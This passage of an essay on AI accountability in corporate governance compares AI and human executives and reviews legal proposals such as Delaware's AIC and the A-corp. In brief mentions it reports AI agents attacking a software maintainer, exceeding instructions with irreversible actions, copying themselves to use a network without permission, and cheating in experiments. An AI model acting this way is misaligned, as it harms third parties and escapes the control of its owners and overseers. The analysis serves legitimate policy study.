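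The obvious answer to Matthias and Sparrow, as Vallor and Vierkant (2024) note in *Find the Gap*, is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine and can answer for that choice. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich develops this answer in detail for military commanders. He says a commander controls an outcome if it would happen whenever the commander gave a certain order, and would not happen otherwise. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs a particular building, because in slightly different conditions it would have picked another, but does control whether it might bomb something. Similarly, a chief executive who lets an AI system decide which plants to close controls whether the company risks a bad closure, and can fairly be asked to justify that risk.

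This makes the chief executive responsible for the risk, but it does not establish responsibility for the closure of a particular plant. Anyone who wants that stronger conclusion has to argue either that the chief executive had control over the closure or that responsibility does not require control. But a chief executive who appoints a human manager is in much the same position, since nobody can foresee everything a manager will do. The gap in Himmelreich's argument therefore applies to human managers as well as machines.

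Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, reaches a less settled conclusion. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots redesign the car around it. He doubts that whoever pressed the button should bear all the responsibility for the altered car, but he also denies that the robots decided anything, because they cannot refuse the input that starts them.

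Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the problem exists. Danaher's summary of the argument, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), is that either people can trace the harm to a human, who is then responsible, or they cannot, in which case nobody is a fitting target and it is a mistake to demand one. The argument is neat, but it doesn't help anyone who has been harmed. A worker who lost a job because of a software error may know that software is no fit target for anger and still want someone to face them.

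Tigard himself observes in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* that people express anger partly to draw out recognition, such as an apology and better behaviour in future. An AI system can easily produce the words of an apology. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer posted an apology and immediately went on submitting contributions to other projects.

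Danaher instead argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients. People cope by pretending that there is no conflict, by passing the choice to someone else, or by choosing and living with the guilt. If they pass the choice to a machine, nobody has to live with the guilt. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes better. A company that must close one of two equally good plants may face such a choice, but a company that closes the wrong plant has made a mistake. Executives also have an interest in describing their unpleasant decisions as tragic.

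Vallor and Vierkant come closest to the parity argument, but they think people and machines differ in their vulnerability. They accept that people often fail Matthias's test too. Tiredness, hunger and unnoticed biases affect people's choices, and the reasons people give afterwards are often invented, much like a chatbot's. If knowledge and control were essential, human responsibility would be in doubt as well. Vallor and Vierkant argue that vulnerability matters more, because blame works by hurting the person blamed, who may come to care about the harm and act more responsibly in future. Software is not vulnerable in this way, and organisations often put the people behind it out of the victims' reach. Fining the company without blaming anyone in particular will not satisfy victims of serious harm.

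Of the replies to the parity argument, this is the hardest to answer, because an insurer can pay a chief executive's settlement but cannot feel ashamed for them. Still, the capacity to feel blame achieves little if nobody blames the person, and settlements usually spare executives that blame. Someone may reasonably hold, as a matter of values, that decisions affecting people's lives belong to a being who could feel their weight, even if nobody ever makes them feel it. Figures on dismissals and settlements cannot refute that view.

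Explanation is a more mixed case. To learn what went wrong, a board needs an accurate account, which need not come from someone who cares. Investigators can run an AI system again with one figure changed and see whether it decides differently, which nobody can do with a chief executive. They need the supplier to give them access, though, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that commercial secrecy is often an obstacle. But an explanation that also acknowledges the harm must come from a person.

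A few philosophers think machines can deserve blame. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends a version of this view and notes that writers in the debate mean different things by responsibility. Sparrow asks who deserves punishment, while others ask who must explain. A machine might well be responsible in some weaker sense, but hardly in the sense that matters to someone who wants remorse.

### One model deciding for thousands of companies

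The parity argument compares one executive with one AI system. But thousands of companies might rely on the same model, which could then make the same mistake in all of them.

Suppose that 1,000 companies each face a decision that they get wrong 5 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, usually between 36 and 64 of them will make a mistake. If they all follow one model that is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them, there is a 95 per cent chance of no mistakes and a 5 per cent chance of 1,000. The average is 50 in both cases, but an economy can absorb 50 bad decisions far more easily than 1,000 at once.

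Real cases would fall between these extremes. If n companies each make the mistake with probability p, and the correlation between any two is r, the variance of the number of mistakes is np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r). The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is about 7 with no correlation and about 69 with a correlation of only 0.1.

Shared mistakes would also be harder to notice. Boards judge chief executives partly by comparing their company's results with those of its rivals. If the rivals use the same model and make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

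Replacing a model also differs from dismissing a person. Dismissing a chief executive solves a problem at one company, but a company that stops using a faulty model leaves it in place everywhere else. Only the supplier can correct it for everyone, and the supplier does not answer to the shareholders of the companies that use the model. Nguyen and colleagues add that dominant suppliers can set the terms on which other companies use their models. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers the responsibility gap especially troubling when an AI agent becomes essential to a fragile network, presumably because nobody can then switch it off without causing further damage. However, one correction by the supplier would repair the fault in every company, whereas a thousand executives would each have to learn from the mistake separately.

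Human executives copy one another too. Before 2008, many banks bought the same kinds of mortgage bonds, although each had its own management. The difference is one of degree, but it could be large.

This is a good reason not to let one model make the decisions for most of an industry. But it is not really about accountability, because a model capable of remorse would still make its mistake in a thousand places. The remedies are several competing models, limits on how much any one of them decides, and careful testing before each update. A single company has little reason to pay for these, since its own risk of a mistake is the same 5 per cent whether or not other companies use the same model.

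### The people behind the machine

Handing a decision to a machine may also weaken the accountability of the people who delegate it. The experiments on delegation, in which people cheated more and some managers accepted less responsibility, partly support this worry.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further, offering a mathematical proof that accountability is impossible in groups of people and AI agents under certain formal conditions. The proof is relevant to companies only to the extent that these conditions are realistic, and companies can often change them, for example by limiting what an agent may do without approval.

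Accountability may weaken even if a human stays in charge. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) uses a theoretical model to study how AI changes the relationship between chief executives and their boards. According to an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute on the same question, boards will probably monitor chief executives less once the executives use AI. Directors could use AI too, but it would have to help them more than it helps the chief executive to cancel this effect. That seems unlikely, because chief executives work with AI every day and most independent directors are part-time. If these theoretical predictions are right, requiring a person to make the final decision would protect accountability less than it seems to.

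The usual answer is that the company stays liable whoever decides, and courts have mostly refused to let companies avoid liability by blaming their software. That answer is sound for compensation, but company liability does little to hold individuals accountable, whether a person or a machine caused the loss.

The more serious loss would come if the board handed the decision directly to an AI system, because responsibility for it would move from the chief executive, who faces a modest risk of dismissal, to the directors, who face almost none. Normally the chief executive decides and the board questions the decision. With an AI system deciding, the directors would have to justify the decision to the shareholders, who hardly ever remove directors.

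A company can avoid this by making a senior executive answer to the board for the system. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose something similar for military robots. Under what they call "blank check" responsibility, a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does. The promise means little if nothing happens to that person when the robot fails. But a chief executive who made such a promise would at least have a reason to find out how the system worked, and the board would have someone to question.

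### One failed plant closure and two decision-makers

Suppose that a listed American company makes pumps at two plants. It closes one, which employs 600 people, and moves the work to the other to save $40 million a year. The remaining plant cannot match the closed plant's quality, so customers leave and the company loses $300 million over four years. The forecast was careful and honest, so the mistake was one of judgment. In one version, the chief executive made the decision. In the other, the board had authorised an AI system to decide where the company makes its products, and managers carried out the closure without making a separate decision.

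| Purpose | The chief executive decided | The AI system decided | What the comparison depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter bad decisions | Some risk of dismissal and almost none of a successful lawsuit | The system has nothing to fear, though the people who authorised it may | Evidence on whether fear of dismissal improves such decisions |
| Remove the decision-maker | The board can dismiss the chief executive but often hesitates, and usually pays severance | The board can withdraw the system's authority at once, but might replace it with a similar model | Evidence on what boards do |
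| Compensate those harmed | The company pays what the law and its contracts require, and the chief executive pays nothing | The same | Evidence, which shows little difference |
| Obtain an explanation | Directors can ask questions, and the answers may be self-serving | Investigators can study the records and repeat the decision, but the system's stated reasons may be wrong | Evidence on accuracy, and values on whether a person should have to face the workers |
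| Express blame | Workers and the press can blame the chief executive, but a court almost certainly won't | Blame falls on the people who authorised the system, or on nobody | Values |

The workers' compensation is the easiest to check. American law generally requires 60 days' notice of a large plant closure. If the company gave only 20, it would owe the workers pay for the other 40, whoever had chosen the date. In either version, the workers would get nothing for most of their losses, including the fall in the value of their houses after the town lost its main employer.

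Delay weakens deterrence and removal in both versions. Boards mostly judge recent results, so the chief executive may never suffer for the closure, or may have retired before the loss became clear. The supplier may have updated the AI system several times by then, and unless the company kept the old version, nobody could examine the one that made the decision.

Blame is the one purpose that a human decision-maker clearly serves better than an AI system, and how much that matters depends on what is given up for it. Suppose that 10 in every 100 closures fail when people decide and 7 when AI systems do. Insisting on a human for the sake of blame then means accepting three more failed closures in every 100, with hundreds of lost jobs in each. Some people may think that is justified, particularly if they believe that workers are owed a human decision. If the AI systems failed 12 times in 100,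 the results alone would be reason enough to keep people in charge, without the accountability objection.

The type of failure also matters. If the directors had ignored repeated reports that the remaining plant was breaking safety law, shareholders could bring an oversight claim against them in either version, and it would be equally unlikely to succeed. But if the chief executive had closed the plant to hide that much of its recorded stock did not exist, regulators who discovered this would probably end the chief executive's career. If an AI system did the same thing to meet a profit target, there might be nobody to prosecute. The parity argument fails in this case because human accountability for misconduct is not weak once somebody discovers it.

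## Legal ways to attach consequences to AI decisions

When an AI system harms a customer, the company that used it usually has to pay. Most proposals for new law would also hold the executives, the company's owners or the AI system itself liable. Executives' liability is a useful test of these proposals because insurance, indemnification and settlements have made it largely ineffective.

### Who may hold office

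Delaware law requires corporate directors to be natural persons, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026), so neither an AI system nor another company can be one. The AI system SKAI, which has a vote on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, could not hold such a seat in a Delaware corporation. Some scholars are open to AI directors. In *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026), Heminway praises a 2024 article by Zhaoyi Li suggesting that an AI agent could do a job much like a director's.

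The rule covers only board seats. It does not stop directors from letting an AI system choose suppliers or decide which plant to close, so a company that wants an AI system to run its business has little need to make it a director.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity and would void any such appointment. The sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, mainly wants to stop people from escaping responsibility by blaming the AI, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). A House committee held hearings in October and November 2025, but the bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*.

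A 2025 Missouri House bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, proposed the same ban. Fox News groups these bills with a 2022 Idaho bill that reserved legal personhood for humans.

Such bans may do less than they seem to. A company could call its AI system a tool instead of a manager and let it go on making the same decisions, unless a court decided that the system was in a "similar role". The bans would make it harder for a company to claim that a machine held the post and was responsible, but courts have mostly rejected that excuse already.

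Governor Gavin Newsom has signed California's No Robo Bosses Act (Hale, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, 2026), which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result and must notify the worker, who can ask which data the employer used. No other American state has a ban like this, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

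The act mainly serves to explain decisions, since a dismissed worker learns something about how the employer reached the decision. Its weak point is the person who corroborates. A supervisor who approves dismissals as hastily as the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment checked their documents would add a name to the decision but little judgment.

### What directors owe when they rely on AI

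Directors who follow an AI system's advice have still made the decision themselves. In Delaware, the business judgment rule would presumably protect them, as usual, only if they informed themselves first. Suppose a board pays $10 billion for a rival because an AI system valued it at $11 billion. If the directors asked what data the system had used, checked how accurate its earlier valuations had been and compared its figure with another estimate, they would almost certainly not be held liable, however badly the deal went.

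If they accepted the figure after twenty minutes without knowing where it came from, they would closely resemble the directors of Trans Union. A judge might find them grossly negligent, but an exculpation clause would still spare them from paying damages. The business judgment rule therefore gives directors a reason to question an AI system's advice and record that they did so, but it poses little threat to them.

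If the board lets the system decide, the law would judge the directors mainly on oversight, since they no longer make each choice. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that a responsible director could not approve an autonomous agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. They consider harm from AI agents foreseeable because, in published cases, agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions. They also think directors ought to know about agents that employees use without permission. Their argument draws heavily on Australian law, and they are promoting their own system for registering AI agents.

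In Delaware, a shareholder who sues directors for failing to oversee an AI system has to show bad faith, not just that the directors should have known about the problem. Directors who had some system for reporting legal problems with the AI would therefore probably win. Foolish but lawful decisions by the AI would count only as business risk, so a board could leave a bad AI decision-maker in place for years with almost no legal danger to its members, just as it could with a bad chief executive.

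### Personal liability for executives

In autumn 2026, two opinion pieces argued that the people who run AI companies should answer personally for harm. One is by Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI who co-founded a company that sells hair growth supplements. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) recalls lying awake over his legal responsibility for the supplements, and thinks this was a good thing. He argues that personal exposure makes managers worry about what a safety checklist leaves out.

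Tsetis would reserve penalties for leaders who release a system they know to be seriously dangerous, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

Dean Baker argues in *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (Resilience, 2026) that existing law is enough if people are prepared to use it. He doubts that the federal government would act, but thinks state prosecutors and private plaintiffs could. His hypothetical cases include an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, and one that falsifies the results of a drug trial.

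Both proposals would help deter wrongdoing and assign blame. But the company and its insurers would probably pay for any civil liability, as they do for executives now. Officers seldom pay anything towards settlements over misstated revenue, even though, as Tsetis points out, an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can already be held personally responsible.

Legislators could prevent this by forbidding the company and insurers to cover the payment. The American rule on recovering executives' bonuses bars the company from reimbursing executives or paying for their insurance, but they may still buy a policy with their own money. Insurance cannot cover a prison sentence, but prosecutors would have to prove what a particular person knew, and many people contribute to the release of an AI system. The failure to convict senior American bankers after 2008 suggests this would be hard.

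Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation in November 2026, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The organisation would pay any fine in such a case, whoever had made the decisions.

Tsetis and Baker focus mainly on the companies that build AI, and their proposals would do little about ordinary management decisions, such as the closure of the pump plant. Tsetis would not punish the developer's chief executive, who would have known nothing about the plant, or the pump company's chief executive, who would have made an honest mistake in trusting the system.

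### Strict liability for the company

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its AI system causes even if nobody was careless. The injured person doesn't have to find out which of many employees, suppliers or agents made the mistake. This closes much of the responsibility gap for compensation, but it doesn't settle who is to blame.

Blycha and colleagues write that the law has not settled whether companies that deploy AI agents should face strict liability. They warn that companies may hold back from using AI agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk. Insurance does not undermine strict liability for companies as it undermines personal liability, because the main aim is to pay the victim, which an insurer can do. Higher premiums would also give a careless company some reason to improve.

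A more serious difficulty is that applying strict liability only to AI systems could encourage companies to keep human managers who make worse decisions. Suppose a company's human managers wrongly harm ten customers a year, each of whom loses $100,000, and an AI system would harm only seven. Customers harmed by the human managers have to prove carelessness, and four succeed, so the company pays $400,000. Under strict liability, all seven customers harmed by the AI system would be compensated without proving carelessness, so the company would pay $700,000. It would save money by keeping the human managers, and three more customers a year would be harmed. Applying strict liability to both would remove this distortion but would be a far larger change in the law.

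Strict liability also does not help shareholders who lose money through a bad decision, because the company would be compensating them with their own money.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

The most detailed proposal is a draft Delaware bill that combines a new kind of company with a requirement to set capital aside. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026) would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. At first, AICs would exist only within a state-supervised trial, with each test lasting up to 24 months. Nobody had formally introduced the bill by mid-November 2026, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

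An AIC would work as follows:

1. A Delaware company applies to a state committee, explains what it wants to test and shows that it can shut the agent down.
2. If the committee approves, the applicant forms an AIC, becomes its only owner and puts in enough cash to meet a minimum that Delaware's Secretary of State sets.
3. The agent runs the business within a stated purpose and must record every action it takes. During the trial it may do business only with organisations, not with individuals.
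4. Anyone the AIC harms can sue it in its own name. The owner is generally not liable if the AIC had enough capital when the harm occurred.

The owner loses this protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it allows business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose.

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, a commentary for Fortune, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that legal form provides a defined target for responsibility and damages. The bill would do this partly by presuming that the agent knows whatever it can derive from its training, and that it intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. These presumptions would help because many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or meant, and it may be impossible to find a person who meant what the machine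 did. However, a Delaware presumption would not automatically apply to federal law, such as the rules on securities fraud.

The proposal supports compensation, explanation and removal. The agent's records would help a court reconstruct a decision, and a court or the state could dissolve the AIC. But the public would see little, because the bill exempts from disclosure the records that owners submit to the state. The owner owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but only the owner may sue in the AIC's name. Boards seldom sue their own members, and an owner is even less likely to sue itself.

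Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, would chair the committee that runs the trial. Norm Ai, whose founder and chief executive is John Nay, is building it, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. In October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

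### Who would pay for a $6 million mistake

The bill lets the Secretary of State set the minimum capital, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the minimum is $1 million. A company sets up an AIC to trade in spare parts and gives it $2 million in cash, and the AIC has no debts. The agent promises parts to a manufacturer without having secured them. The manufacturer's factory stands idle, and a court awards the manufacturer $6 million.

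The AIC had enough capital when the agent made the promise, and it kept to its stated purpose, so the owner's protection appears to hold. The manufacturer collects the AIC's $2 million and loses the other $4 million.

Another part of the draft supports the opposite reading. The owner must keep adding money to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and a creditor may enforce this duty. An AIC that owes $6 million needs assets of more than $7 million, so the owner would have to put in another $5 million. The manufacturer would then be paid in full, and the owner would lose $6 million after recovering the remaining $1 million. The draft is unclear about which provision prevails. Its principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that it is meant to protect owners from liability for what the AI does, which suggests that the first reading is the intended one.

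The bill also allows the AIC to buy insurance but doesn't require it. The last row of the table assumes a $10 million policy under which the AIC pays the first $500,000. All the figures leave out legal fees and premiums.

| Situation | Manufacturer receives | Owner loses | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and the owner's protection holds | $2 million | $2 million | – |
| No insurance, and a creditor can make the owner add capital | $6 million | $6 million | – |
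| Insurance | $6 million | $0.5 million | $5.5 million |

The owner's executives pay nothing in any of the three situations. If the owner were held liable, the AIC would have to reimburse it, unless the liability came from a breach of the owner's duties to the AIC or from an unlawful withdrawal of money. An AIC with no money could not pay, but its insurance could cover the owner too. This closely resembles the arrangement that protects directors and officers.

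The amount at risk could also be much smaller than it looks, because the owner may withdraw profits as long as the AIC remains adequately capitalised. If the agent had earned $20 million before its mistake, the owner could have withdrawn nearly all of it, leaving little more than the $1 million minimum for the manufacturer.

A settlement would probably follow the same logic. When a company is insolvent, investors' lawyers sometimes go after rich directors, as they did at WorldCom. With an AIC, the rich party is the owner, whom the law would protect from the start. A manufacturer with a claim against an AIC that has $2 million might sensibly accept $1.5 million to avoid a long lawsuit.

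The result therefore depends almost entirely on the minimum capital and on whether insurance is compulsory. A minimum of $1 million might suit a small trading business but would be far too low for an AIC that managed a chemical plant. Compulsory insurance would secure more compensation for victims, and the insurer would have its own money at stake when it decided whether the agent was safe enough to cover, but the owner would have less to lose from a mistake.

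### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues go further than Delaware, because they want the law to deter the AI agents themselves. They start with the problem of identifying the agents. In their hypothetical example, a householder lets an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' systems, and together they use a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say where the one that approved the connection came from.

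One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. A contract or payment would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate. Every recognised action could therefore be traced to an identifiable human owner, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

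The more ambitious part concerns incentives. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would own both. An agent in charge would therefore avoid acts that might lead to damages and share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues stress that none of this requires an agent to be conscious or care about the law.

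The proposal serves deterrence more directly than any other, but it assumes that agents will look after the A-corp's resources over a long period. Damages awarded three years later would not deter an agent whose only goal is to finish this week's task. There is also little evidence yet that penalties change what agents do. Most of the agents in Vaid's experiments still cheated after reading of a teammate's penalty, though they faced no penalty themselves. Badly run A-corps would also take time to disappear, and their victims would bear some of the losses.

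Insurance would weaken this deterrent just as it weakens the threat of lawsuits against directors. An A-corp whose insurer covered all but the first $500,000 of a $6 million judgment would lose a twelfth of what it would have lost uninsured. Higher premiums would restore some of the incentive, but only if the agent planned far enough ahead to consider them.

### Legal personhood for the AI system

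The AIC and the A-corp are legal persons, as any company is. A further step would be to make the AI system itself a legal person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can assign separately, so a court could punish an AI system without society giving it the right to vote or settling whether it is conscious.

Maritime law offers a model for acting directly against an AI agent. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies, so a court may arrest the ship and sell it to pay the judgment if the owner doesn't appear. Similarly, an AI agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers might keep running for years after its owner's death. If it then caused harm, a court could seize its money or order its software to be shut down.

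The case for personhood is strongest when there is nobody else to sue. Personhood might have helped the software maintainer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked, since nobody could identify the agent's operator, but only if the agent had owned something worth seizing. When the owner is known, making the AI system the defendant adds little for the victim and could give the owner an excuse. The British Columbia tribunal rejected a version of that excuse when it held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. Ohio's bill would rule out that excuse by denying AI systems any form of legal personhood.

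Arresting an AI agent may also be less effective than arresting a ship, because the agent may have copies on other servers, perhaps in other countries, that would keep running. The A-corp avoids part of this problem because its money and certificate belong to a single registered entity, however many copies of the agent exist. But it would not cover an agent that acts without such an entity, and the people most likely to release such an agent are those who do not want to be found.
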